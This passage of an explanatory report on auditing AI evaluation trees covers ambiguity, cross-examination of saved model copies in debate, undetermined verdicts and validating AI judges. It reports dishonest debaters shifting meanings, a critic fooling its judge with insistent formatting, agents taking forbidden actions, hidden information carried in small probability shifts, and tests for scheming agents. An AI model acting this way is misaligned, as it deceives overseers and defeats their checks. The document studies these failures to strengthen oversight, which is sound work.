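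Instructions have also had uneven effects. Stricter translation prompts helped Mohamed and colleagues' models. Telling models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. The certainty instruction mostly balanced the errors, with models lowering certainty about as often as they raised it. But when Peters and Chin-Yee told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, the number of its medical summaries with broad conclusions rose from 65 to 80.

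Giving the writer the original material worked better. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) had agents explore small simulated worlds with hidden rules. Each agent in a chain of eight played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, it scored 1.65 out of 5 when each writer saw only the previous note and its own game. It scored 3.47 when the writer could also read the records of all earlier games, even though the notes were not longer. A single agent that remembered everything scored 4.24, so access to the records recovered about 70% of the loss. It recovered 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for a weaker model.

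Asking the writers to revise the previous note, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference. Notes of 1,500 characters helped about as much as access to the records, apparently because they had room for observations as well as conclusions. When a note stated a rule wrongly, GPT-6.1 Sol corrected it in the next note only 16% of the time and repeated it 60% of the time. These worlds were artificial, and many of the losses came from rules that no single agent had worked out, whereas the child in an evaluation tree may have fully understood the answer. But the remedy is easy to copy, and whoever writes an answer several levels up should be able to read the original bottom answers as well as the latest summary of them.

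A fixed format can help with requirements. Sun and colleagues restored four items to 64 damaged messages: that the action must stop, what condition is missing, who can resolve it, and what to do meanwhile. The next agent then recognised the requirement in 99.2% of cases, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. When they left out only the statement that the action must stop, recognition was 40.6%.

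They also left the messages damaged and told the next agent to check for authorisation. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the messages still misrepresented the requirement. A parent can likewise reach the right decision from an answer it has misunderstood, so an auditor should compare the recorded meanings even when the decision looks correct. In a long chain, each summary can include the bottom answer's exact wording, so that the auditor can check its quantities, hedges, conditions and source against the version at the top.

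## Resolving an ambiguity: asking, defining, cross-examining or rejecting

If a node passes on every reasonable reading of an ambiguous answer, or fails on every one, the auditor can give that verdict without resolving the ambiguity. The auditor has to resolve the ambiguity in "98% accurate", because the verdict on the hospital's plan changes with the reading.

| What the auditor can do | What it costs | When it fails |
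|---|---|---|
| Take the most favourable reading | Nothing | The answerer was vague on purpose |
| Take the least favourable reading | Nothing | An honest answer was short |
| Reject the node | Someone has to redo it | An honest answer was short |
| Look up how the parent used the answer | Reading one more node | The child meant something else |
| Require definitions, units or a fixed format | Planning, and longer answers | Nobody foresaw the ambiguity |
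| Ask the child a follow-up question | One exchange | The child fits its reply to the challenge |
| Cross-examine a copy of the child | A saved record and several extra answers | The copy is evasive, or nobody can find the flaw |

### Generous and strict readings

In conversation, people usually give an unclear sentence its most sensible meaning, but an auditor who does this rewards vagueness. If each reading of a claim has a 20% chance of being true, a claim with only one reading passes 20% of the time. A claim with eight readings, as many as "the displacement due to the iceberg" had, passes 83% of the time if the readings are independent (1 − 0.8⁸). Real readings are seldom independent, but a dishonest answerer still gains from each one left open.

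Judging an answer by its least favourable reading has the opposite fault, because it rejects honest answers. Suppose an answer is true as intended, and each of seven other readings has an independent 80% chance of being true. An auditor who requires every reading to be true will pass the answer only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). The least favourable reading of "98% accurate" was that the scanner has 98% overall accuracy but misses every ill child. If the auditor assumed that reading, the hospital could lose a good scanner just because the child node gave a short answer.

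The auditor can use the two readings together to settle some nodes with little effort. A node that fails even on the most generous reading should fail, and one that passes even on the strictest should pass. Only the nodes in between need more work. When testing the generous reading, the auditor has to use the same meaning for the child's answer and the parent's step.

Automatic rejection penalizes honest answerers who had to be brief, just as the strict reading does. It also helps anyone who wants a node to fail, because a determined critic can find a second reading of almost any sentence. Rejection makes more sense when the question itself has no definite answer. A reader of the OpenAI debate write-up by Barnes and colleagues gave the example "Are viruses alive?", where the dispute is about the definition of life and a more specific question would be more useful. If whoever wrote the ambiguous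 answer is still available, the auditor can return the node with the competing readings written out, which takes much less work than starting again.

### Looking up the parent's use

The parent node's next step often shows which reading matters. If the parent node concludes that doctors can treat every flagged child without a second test, that conclusion depends on 98% being the predictive value. The auditor can then check whether the child node's evidence supports that figure, and at this hospital it doesn't.

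This works even if nobody finds out what the child's answer was intended to mean. The conclusion is sound if the evidence supports the answer in the sense the parent's step requires, and the step is valid in that sense. But the auditor has to check the evidence again for that sense. Otherwise the auditor is again being generous, by assuming that the answer meant whatever the parent's step required.

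### Fixing definitions and formats in advance

A parent can prevent many ambiguities by specifying the form of the answer. In the scanner tree, it could ask the child to fill in two counts:

*Children with pneumonia: 98 of 100 flagged. Children without pneumonia: 2 of 100 flagged.*

This has fewer than 100 characters and makes clear what the percentage measures. The parent can calculate the predictive value at its own hospital from these counts, so the child can give the same answer whichever measure the parent needs.

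A fixed format also commits the child node to an answer before it has information about how anyone will use or challenge that answer. But the format covers only the ambiguities that somebody foresaw. For example, the counts above don't show who decided which children had pneumonia, or how.

Definitions need checking too. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) gives AI debaters a list of ways to attack an argument, two of which are to argue that a definition is too broad (it covers cases it should not) or too narrow (it omits cases it should cover). An auditor can test a definition of "children" the same way, by asking whether it includes newborns and 17-year-olds and whether the trial enrolled any.

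### Why a follow-up question can fail

If the child is honest, asking it what it meant is usually the simplest solution. The best follow-up questions have answers that the auditor can check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives an example in which an AI model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser notices that Lee is both a keynote speaker and a panelist, and asks whether Lee can attend both sessions. The model has to point to the two entries, which show a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. The overlap refutes the claim. A satisfactory answer would not have proved it, because there could be a conflict elsewhere in the schedule.

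The auditor also has to think of what to ask, and models are not always good at this. In *AppSci-Bench*, even the best model drew out fewer of a simulated user's requirements than people did.

A strategic child is harder to deal with because it can tell why the auditor is asking and choose whichever meaning of "98%" it can defend against that challenge, while still answering each reasonable question clearly.

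Barnes and colleagues saw this happen in their debates about physics. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied, the dishonest one asked what "varying" meant and then added a new question. The honest debater could try to explain that its opponent was now defending a phrase in a different sense from the one it had used earlier. This worked only sometimes, because the judge had to follow a complicated point about wording in very little text.

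An opponent's presence seems to make a judge less trusting. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares debate with "consultancy", in which a judge model questions a single model that argues for an answer. When the arguing model could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted its choice more often in consultancy than in debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate improved on consultancy if the judge model was capable enough. Neither result isolates the effect of follow-up questions.

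An opponent can also adapt. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton at Google DeepMind trained one model to solve mathematics problems and another to criticise the solutions. The critic saw the solution before choosing its attack, which seemed to give it a clear advantage. It sometimes found real mistakes, but its criticisms also used bold type, capital letters and insistent claims of a catastrophic flaw. In early experiments with no limit on the length of its visible criticism, the critic fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed, so the researchers had to impose one.

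### How cross-examination works

In AI safety, unlike in a courtroom, cross-examination means questioning a copy of the answerer. The auditor asks what the child's answer meant, but puts the question to a copy of the child that knows nothing of what happened after it gave that answer. The copy therefore can't adapt its reply to those later events. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true.

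With an AI model, someone can easily make a copy by running the same model again on the record up to the moment when it wrote the statement. This resembles the pointers to fixed versions of a helper in strong HCH.

Barnes and colleagues built cross-examination into a debate. In each round, each debater writes an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters including the claim it supports. Each then writes up to 250 characters of objections to the other's argument. A debater can concede or challenge an objection, and the next round is about one of the challenged objections. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

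A debater can cross-examine instead of making an argument:

1. The debater chooses an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer by the opponent.
2. The debater writes a question about it of at most 200 characters.
3. The system makes a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing the chosen text.
4. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
5. The debater can repeat the question to fresh copies, perhaps ten times, and pick one answer to show the judge.

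The record contains the question, the chosen answer and who gave it. The rest of the questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on it.

The prime number example shows how this helps. The dishonest debater had claimed 3 primes "between 0 and 5" and 2 "between 5 and 10". Before objecting, the honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using <, > and =. The copy answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10. The two ranges then don't overlap, so their counts can be added, but the second range contains only one prime, 7, and the honest debater knows to challenge the second count. If the copy had included 5 in both ranges, the honest debater would have challenged the way the counts were added.

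### The iceberg in three cases

The same method applies to the argument that when the iceberg's air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. The honest debater asks an earlier copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only the volume of ice below it.

| What the copy usually answers | What the honest debater attacks | Why the attack works |
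|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | The step from greater displacement to spilling water | Water spills only if the total displacement increases |
| The ice and the air | The claim that the iceberg sinks lower | The air doesn't sink, it escapes |
| Neither, or no clear answer | The refusal to explain | The argument depends on a phrase its author won't define |

In the first case, the dishonest debater has admitted that part of the iceberg is missing from the calculation. In the second case, the conclusion would follow if the claim were true, but the claim is false. In either case, the honest debater can quote the copy's answer, so the dishonest debater can't switch to the other meaning without contradicting itself.

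The third case is less certain. A copy might have a good reason to reject both options, since the honest debater may have left out the intended meaning. Barnes and colleagues suggest rewording the question to meet the copy's objection, and showing the judge the exchange if the copy still avoids answering. They admit that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method. They are hopeful mainly because an argument has to rest on specific claims, so a debater who says that a claim is neither true nor false shouldn't be able to use it as a premise later.

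### What cross-examination adds in theory

In its theoretical analysis of ordinary debate, *AI safety via debate* (2018) replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, so the judge's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If both debaters play as well as possible, such a judge can reach the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who can win a board game with a limited number of moves. The computer tries one line of play, erases it, and reuses the memory for the next. A debate is also such a game. A computer with enough memory to hold the transcript could work out the winner by trying every possible debate, so ordinary debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE.

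Ambiguity arises when a problem needs more memory than the transcript can hold. Suppose the debaters disagree about a computation with 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion. If they could describe the computer's state exactly, the honest debater could halve the disputed stretch 40 times and find a single faulty step. But each missing bit doubles the number of states that fit a description, so the dishonest debater can interpret the middle state differently for each half.

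With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate for any digit at any point in the computation. Each digit is 0 or 1, so the copy gives one of the two answers at least half the time. Taking the more likely answer for each digit gives one exact state for each moment, as if the dishonest debater had written out the whole computation in advance. The honest debater can then find the faulty step and steer the debate towards it.

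By then, the dispute involves only a few digits, which the judge can read. If the dishonest debater keeps them, the step is visibly wrong. If it changes one to repair the step, the honest debater asks fresh copies from the start of the debate for that digit. Each copy has at least a 50% chance of giving the original answer, so ten copies will expose the contradiction at least 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.5¹⁰).

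Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. Imagine a short set of rules that describes a jigsaw with 2⁴⁰ pieces. Nobody could read the whole layout, but a judge could ask one copy of a debater which piece goes in a certain place and another copy which piece goes beside it. If the copies can't coordinate, they can avoid the risk of contradicting each other only by working from the same layout, and a layout with a mistake has pieces that don't fit. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and computer scientists generally believe it is larger.

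One reader of the write-up asked for the theorem in standard terms because the linked proof was hard to follow. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) later accepted the result, but only for debaters who have unlimited computing power and play optimally. It remains unclear whether debate works when debaters have limited computing power.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses part of this problem. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The models must be able to write out reasoning that people could in principle check with enough care. In the version that allows for chance, a separate copy of each debater also supplies a random number at each step, and the two numbers together determine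 what happens next. A copy that doesn't know the rest of the debate can't pick a number to suit its own side.

Cross-examination has another meaning in some of this literature. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), it means that one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single error. For a calculation with about a million elementary operations, the judge needs to read only 23 bits. But nobody questions a copy of a debater, so the method doesn't deal with shifting meanings in the same way.

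### What could go wrong

The method depends first on isolating the copy. If it can see the later challenge, or receive a message from another copy, it can adapt its answer just as the original would. In a node audit, the question should therefore not mention how the parent used the answer. For example, "Of which children is this 98%?" reveals less about that use than "Does this 98% mean that doctors can treat every child it flags?"

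The theoretical argument also assumes that each debater can predict the other's answers, because both are copies of one model. A reader objected that identical models might spend their effort on different things. If each copy had its own puzzle to solve, it might know little about the other's. Someone replied that the debaters could share their internal calculations as well as their training, but called this uncertain. An auditor who can ask the copies has less need to predict their answers, at least when a few questions are enough.

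A debater who answers consistently may still be impossible to refute if nobody can find the flaw in the argument. Elizabeth Barnes once played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was fairly sure that the dishonest argument was wrong, because a difference would allow a perpetual motion machine if no energy were lost, but she couldn't find the faulty step. Cross-examination would not have helped, because the argument's meaning was not the problem.

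A similar difficulty arises in very long calculations. Suppose a dishonest argument contains eight errors and the honest debater can't tell where they are. Each time the debate moves to a randomly chosen half of the remaining argument, it excludes about half of the remaining errors. After ten such choices, the chance that any error remains is less than 1% (8/2¹⁰).

Repeated questioning can also be unfair to an honest answerer. If a copy gives a careless answer 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten copies will do so (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the opponent may show only that answer. Letting debaters choose which answer to show helps expose contradictions, but an auditor should see all ten.

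The incentives might also cause trouble in training. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but has to agree with its own copies, and the opponent thinks the same way they do. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which teammates lose unless they choose the same move. If all four players are copies and nobody can send a secret message, the other team can use any reasoning that a player uses to predict their teammate's move. The researchers suspect that this game has no stable solution.

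Finally, an answerer can be consistent and correct and still mislead. For example, a child that consistently means sensitivity can still choose to report the most flattering of three trials. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied a related problem in the protocol in which copies supply random numbers. The debater states probabilities, and the judge tolerates small errors in them. A debater can shift each number slightly without affecting its chance of winning, and the pattern of shifts can carry information about an unrelated matter. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This result comes from a mathematical model, but it applies to any rule that checks only whether each answer is close enough. The researchers suggest checking for the same small bias over several rounds.

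### Doing it with people

Since nobody can copy a person, Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes for human debaters.

In the simpler one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer about an earlier statement can return the debate to that point. The opponent confirms the answer, and both continue from there with its meaning fixed. This relies on good faith, because a debater who is losing could keep going back. It works best if the debaters explain their meanings to each other in advance.

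The other version uses teams of two. Ann and Bob debate while their partners wait outside, and both can write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Ann suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner comes back, reads the debate and notes only up to the original statement, and answers the same question Bob answered. Ann's partner then reads everything and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Ann's team wins the debate.

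Barnes and colleagues had not tested the team version when they published it, and readers soon found weaknesses. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always make the challenge. One reader suggested that Ann ask a yes-or-no question instead and win if Bob and his partner disagree. But Ann could ask something so obscure that two honest people might well answer differently. Bob and his partner could also agree to say "yes" to everything. To prevent this, another reader suggested randomly reversing the question for one of them, so one is asked whether the animal is a dog and the other whether it is not.

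A human node audit can use the notes without the game. Whoever writes "98%" also writes one line on what it means, and nobody at the parent node can change that line. If a question comes up later, a second person reads only the child's question, evidence, answer and note, and says which reading these support. This person may misunderstand the author, but has no reason to choose a reading to suit the challenge.

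### What has been tested

There is little direct evidence on cross-examination. Barnes and colleagues reported that it seemed promising in several practical examples, but they gave no success rate. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said it was one of the things that had made their debate method feel much more promising, because it forces a debater to keep to one story.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether judges do better when language models cross-examine saved copies of each other. The closest work doesn't use saved copies. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that adding a critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by training with a model's verdicts instead of the correct answers, but their critic argued with the solution it had seen and didn't question an earlier version of the solution's author. The attacks in *Multi-Agent Debate for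 Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* come from a stage called cross-examination, in which debaters challenge each other's claims.

Human competitions offer little help with this question. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former competitive debater, describes American policy debate, in which each opening speech is followed by three minutes of questions. The speaker remembers everything and can see where the questions are leading, so the questioning is closer to an ordinary follow-up. The post does address another way of adapting, in which AI critics save their best attack for the last turn. Policy debate forbids new arguments in the final speeches. The author also thought it would be interesting to retry the 2020 approach with current models. Researchers who replied were more doubtful about copying human formats, partly because competitors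 learn to exploit the rules.

### Using cross-examination on one node

Cross-examination would be fairly easy to test on an evaluation tree, because the child's answer is short and the auditor needs only to settle its meaning. When an AI model answers a node, the system should save the exact model version, its settings and everything it had read. The auditor can then question copies of the model long after the parent has used the answer.

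For the scanner, the auditor could give ten fresh copies the child's original record and ask, "Of which group of children is this 98%?" This open question is better than asking whether the figure is the predictive value, since a copy might simply agree. The auditor should keep all ten answers and compare them with the trial:

- If nine or ten copies say "children with pneumonia", the auditor can record that reading and check whether the parent used it. A single different answer is weak evidence of dishonesty.
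- If the copies divide evenly between two groups, the answer had no settled meaning even for its author. The child should answer again in a fixed format.
- If most copies won't name a group, the auditor should ask once more in different words. After that, the parent should not rely on the figure.

Ten short answers take a model little compute, but the auditor doesn't need them for every node. Checking the evidence and how the parent uses the subanswer will settle many cases, and an ordinary follow-up question is enough when the child has no incentive to mislead. Cross-examination is most useful when the child might gain from changing its meaning and the decision depends on what it originally meant.

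## Recording a verdict when the node cannot be settled

An auditor may not be able to find out what "98%" meant. Ten copies of the child may split evenly when questioned, or nobody may have saved the record needed to make the copies. In other nodes, the page that gives the patients' ages may be missing. If the only verdicts are pass and fail, the auditor has to guess, and a supervisor reading the results later can't tell the guess from a well-founded verdict.

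### Four verdicts

Adding two verdicts removes the need to guess:

| Verdict | When the auditor gives it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The answer meets the standard on every reasonable reading, or on the one that parent and child share | Nothing |
| Fail | The answer misses the standard on every reasonable reading, or on the shared one | Someone redoes the node |
| Undetermined for lack of context | Information the auditor has not seen could change the verdict | Someone finds the information |
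| Undetermined for ambiguity | The verdict depends on the reading, and the auditor can't establish which one applies | Someone fixes the meaning |

With each verdict, the auditor records the reading used and the context seen. An entry for the scanner might be:

*Undetermined for lack of context. Reading: of 100 children with pneumonia, the scanner flags 98. Seen: question, answer, results page of the trial. Missing: the patients' ages.*

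With these details recorded, the next person knows what to look for. A pass verdict needs the same details, because a supervisor may have to withdraw it after learning that the parent node used a different reading.

"Undetermined" also differs from "equal". The hospital can safely buy the cheaper scanner if A and B are equally good, but not if nobody can tell which is better.

AI judges often miss this distinction. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to a travel question. One lists two options with their costs, and the other makes a single short recommendation. Each is better on two of the four criteria, but the criteria have no weights. One reasonable weighting favors the first reply by 0.70 to 0.30, and another favors the second by the same margin.

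In the main test, six models compared pairs of replies using exact scores on five criteria. The instructions banned weights and majority voting, and required the answer "underdetermined" whenever each reply was better on at least one criterion. The models made no mistakes on pairs with a clear winner or identical scores. On the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, they named a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

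Three models using step-by-step reasoning broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't supply a weighting that the criteria omit. When GPT-6.1 Sol judged the replies themselves under criteria with no stated weighting, it did not state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. An auditor who adds an assumption to reach a verdict should therefore write it down as part of the reading.

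### A sample of 200 nodes

Suppose a supervisor samples 200 nodes from a tree of several thousand. Auditors pass 150, fail 10 and leave 40 undetermined. With full information, the failure rate in the sample could be anywhere from 5% (10 of 200), if all 40 would pass, to 25% (50 of 200), if all 40 would fail.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting a range like this when some test questions have more than one correct answer. In the paper's simulation, the range was much narrower when the testers knew which questions these were than when they knew only how many there were. The same is true of an audit. Suppose the auditors had to pass or fail all 200 nodes, reported 30 failures, and mentioned only that 40 of the verdicts were guesses. The guesses might include all 30 failures or none of them, so the true failure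 rate could be anywhere from 0% to 35%.

To narrow the range of 5% to 25%, the supervisor picks 20 of the 40 undetermined nodes at random. New auditors receive the full context, including an explanation of any unclear wording, and fail 6 of the 20. That 30% rate suggests about 12 failures among the 40. Adding the original 10 failures gives about 22 out of 200, or 11%.

The supervisor has to choose the 20 nodes to re-audit at random. If the supervisor chose the ones that looked easiest to settle, the other 20 might well be worse.

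The estimate has two sources of sampling error. Only half of the undetermined nodes had a second audit, and the 200 nodes are themselves a sample of the tree. For the whole tree, the variance is approximately

0.11 × 0.89 / 200 + (40/200)² × (0.22/20) × (1 − 20/40) ≈ 0.00049 + 0.00022 = 0.00071,

where 0.22 is the variance of the pass-or-fail results in the re-audit. The square root is about 2.7 percentage points, and 1.96 times that gives a 95% margin of 5.2 points.

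| What the supervisor estimates | Estimate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate among the 200 sampled nodes | 11% | 8% to 14% |
| Failure rate in the whole tree | 11% | 6% to 16% |

Re-auditing all 40 would remove the second term but would only reduce the whole tree's margin to 4.3 points. After the first 20, the supervisor may learn more by sampling new nodes.

Dropping the undetermined nodes would have given 10 failures out of 160, or 6.25%. This is little more than half the better estimate, because dropping those nodes amounts to assuming that they fail as often as the others, and in the re-audit they failed almost five times as often.

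Some nodes may remain unsettled even with full context. If 6 of the 20 fail, 11 pass and 3 stay undetermined, the estimate becomes a range of 11% to 14%, before sampling error. All these figures also depend on the 160 definite verdicts being correct, which only a second audit of some of those nodes can check.

### Finding out why auditors disagree

An auditor who sees only one meaning won't record an ambiguity. The first sign of ambiguity is often that two auditors give the same node different verdicts, but carelessness or a hard question can also cause disagreement.

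Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 papers on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers. They separate several sources of bad labels that need different remedies:

| Source | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The judge didn't follow the instructions | Train the judge or give feedback |
| Ambiguity | The instructions contain too little information | Rewrite the instructions |
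| Impossibility | The item contains too little information | Process the data again or leave the item out |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on personal values or beliefs | Make the instructions or categories more exact |
| Identity | The wrong kind of judge gave the label, such as an AI model asked what people prefer | Use different judges |

Their "ambiguity" and "impossibility" correspond closely to the two undetermined verdicts. They also cite a study of managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large groups of workers, although unclear tasks were the more likely cause. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that judges disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two datasets of AI answer ratings, and that error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

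To help identify the cause, the auditors each write down their reading of the node, judge it again after someone has restated it with a single meaning, and compare their explanations.

| Step | If the cause is ambiguity | If it is error | If it is difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the reading | Readings differ | Readings match | Readings match |
| Restate and judge again | Verdicts usually converge | The careless auditor usually corrects the slip | Verdicts still differ |
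| Compare explanations | Each is sound on its own reading | One contains a mistake its author withdraws | Each is plausible but incomplete |

Asking a model whether a text is ambiguous is a poor substitute for checking whether raters apply it the same way. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a test with 20 written policies, ten designed to make raters agree and ten to make them disagree. A measure based on how raters applied the policies ranked the ten designed for agreement as the least ambiguous. Models that rated ambiguity directly put the policies in almost the reverse order. The policies were built to look misleading, so ordinary text should cause fewer mistakes. A model's own uncertainty isn't a reliable sign of ambiguity either, because a model can be uncertain about a clear problem that is too hard for it (*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*,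 2025).

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the best example of comparing explanations. Four people read 500 pairs of sentences on which earlier judges had disagreed. They decided whether the first sentence made the second true, false or neither, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

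One pair began with a statement that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, followed by the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5. One person called this a contradiction but later rejected their own reason for saying so, presumably because a low minimum doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the others accepted the reason, so a majority vote among colleagues would have missed the mistake.

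By this test, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 (1 would be perfect) when the researchers removed the reasons that the people who wrote them had rejected. Each pair still had 1.5 labels on average, so much of the disagreement was not due to carelessness. Some people may also have changed their minds because a colleague's reason persuaded them, rather than because they noticed a mistake.

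Repeating a judgement without seeing anyone else's reasons avoids that problem. An auditor who keeps changing the verdict on an unchanged node is probably finding it difficult or working carelessly. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a check. The check is easy with AI auditors, which can start again with no memory of the first attempt. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) also compared people's judgements with their own later evaluations and found that disagreement mainly reflected stable habits of individual judges, so the record should name the auditor.

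Asking auditors for a range instead of a single number can separate doubt from disagreement. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), Chen and Zhang had people mark the lowest and highest ratings they considered acceptable. If two auditors say the chance that a node is sound is "20% to 80%" and "25% to 85%", both are unsure and probably need more context. If they say "5% to 15%" and "85% to 95%", each is confident, and they should compare how they read the node. Ought's film judges gave single probabilities, so it is unclear whether their answers varied widely because of doubt or disagreement.

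Chen and Zhang tested a remedy for each case on ratings of word similarity and of rude comments. Adding context narrowed the ranges for the most ambiguous tenth of items by 21% and 26%, respectively. Guidelines written after a discussion reduced disagreement on the most disputed tenth by 22% and 11%. Each tenth was only five of a task's 50 items, and extreme scores tend to fall on a second measurement even without a remedy. Adding context to every item slightly increased disagreement, which is a reason to choose the remedy node by node.

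### Testing AI auditors when two verdicts are defensible

Supervisors usually test an AI auditor by comparing its verdicts with people's. This comparison can select the wrong model if everyone has to choose a single verdict for each node. Suppose a person thinks both pass and fail are defensible for 40 nodes and always chooses pass. Model A also considers both defensible but always chooses fail. Model B considers only pass defensible. Model B matches the person's verdict on all 40 nodes and Model A matches on none, even though Model A agrees with the person that both verdicts are defensible.

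| Test | Model A agrees with the person | Model B agrees with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one verdict | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Mark every defensible verdict | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, express the problem as

*O* = *F* × *E* × *θ*.

Here *θ* describes which sets of verdicts people would consider defensible after careful thought, *E* describes their mistakes, and *F* describes how they choose one verdict from a set. An ordinary test measures only the result, *O*. In the example, the person and model A have the same *θ* but different *F*.

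The final version of that paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, reports tests of nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed as much as 31% worse than those selected by letting raters mark every reasonable answer. Before choosing an AI auditor, a supervisor can have raters mark every reasonable answer for a sample of nodes.

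The 2024 framework counts an answer as correct if it is right on any reasonable reading. For example, an American might take "William is such a Cheesehead!" as a friendly name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader might know "Cheesehead" as a wartime insult. Accepting either answer is fair when testing a model's general ability, but too generous for a node audit, because the parent node's answer will depend on one particular reading.

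Using more AI auditors may hide a dispute instead of revealing it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam. The examiners broadly agreed on ten. The other five were answers to a question for which the official rules didn't say how to grade a correct conclusion that omits the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2.

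Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. Three scored between the lenient and strict examiners, and one came close to the strict examiner, but not consistently. A supervisor who saw only the models' scores might have thought the question was settled. The study had only one disputed question, but it is a reason to check which rule supports a unanimous verdict before accepting it.

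### Subtasks that remain matters of judgement

Experts who agree on what a question means and read the same evidence may still disagree about the answer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this will often happen when AI agents do the research needed to make later agents safe.

In one example, researchers want to know whether a new agent is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Deploying it to find out could be dangerous, so they rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests and experiments on other models. Someone then has to judge how much this evidence reveals about the new agent, and no clear criteria exist for that judgement. Splitting the task into subquestions doesn't avoid the problem, because one of them will ask how relevant a particular experiment is. A wrong answer could invalidate every safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

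Agreement among experts wouldn't prove them right either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that 19th-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a substance thought to carry light, without supporting evidence. They also expect AI agents trained to win human approval to make mainly the mistakes that human reviewers miss. They accept that splitting a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research.

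An audit can still report whether the parent's conclusion depends on the dispute. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 5% chance that an agent is scheming, and the agent then passes a test that every honest agent would pass. Five experts estimate the chance *d* that the test would have exposed a scheming agent at 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%. The remaining risk is

0.05 × (1 − *d*) / (0.05 × (1 − *d*) + 0.95),

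which is 4.0% for the lowest estimate and 1.6% for the highest. The verdict on the parent's answer, "The risk is low enough to deploy", depends on the limit it has to meet:

| Highest acceptable risk | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 5% | Pass, because all five estimates support the answer |
| 2% | Undetermined, because only the estimate of 70% supports it |
| 1% | Fail, because none of the estimates supports it |

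The auditor can also check how the child reported the dispute. An answer such as "The test would expose 60% of scheming agents" should fail if it presents one expert's opinion as settled, while "Five experts gave estimates from 20% to 70%" can pass. The experts may share a mistake that puts the true figure outside that range, so a pass at the 5% limit means only that the answer holds for every estimate they gave.

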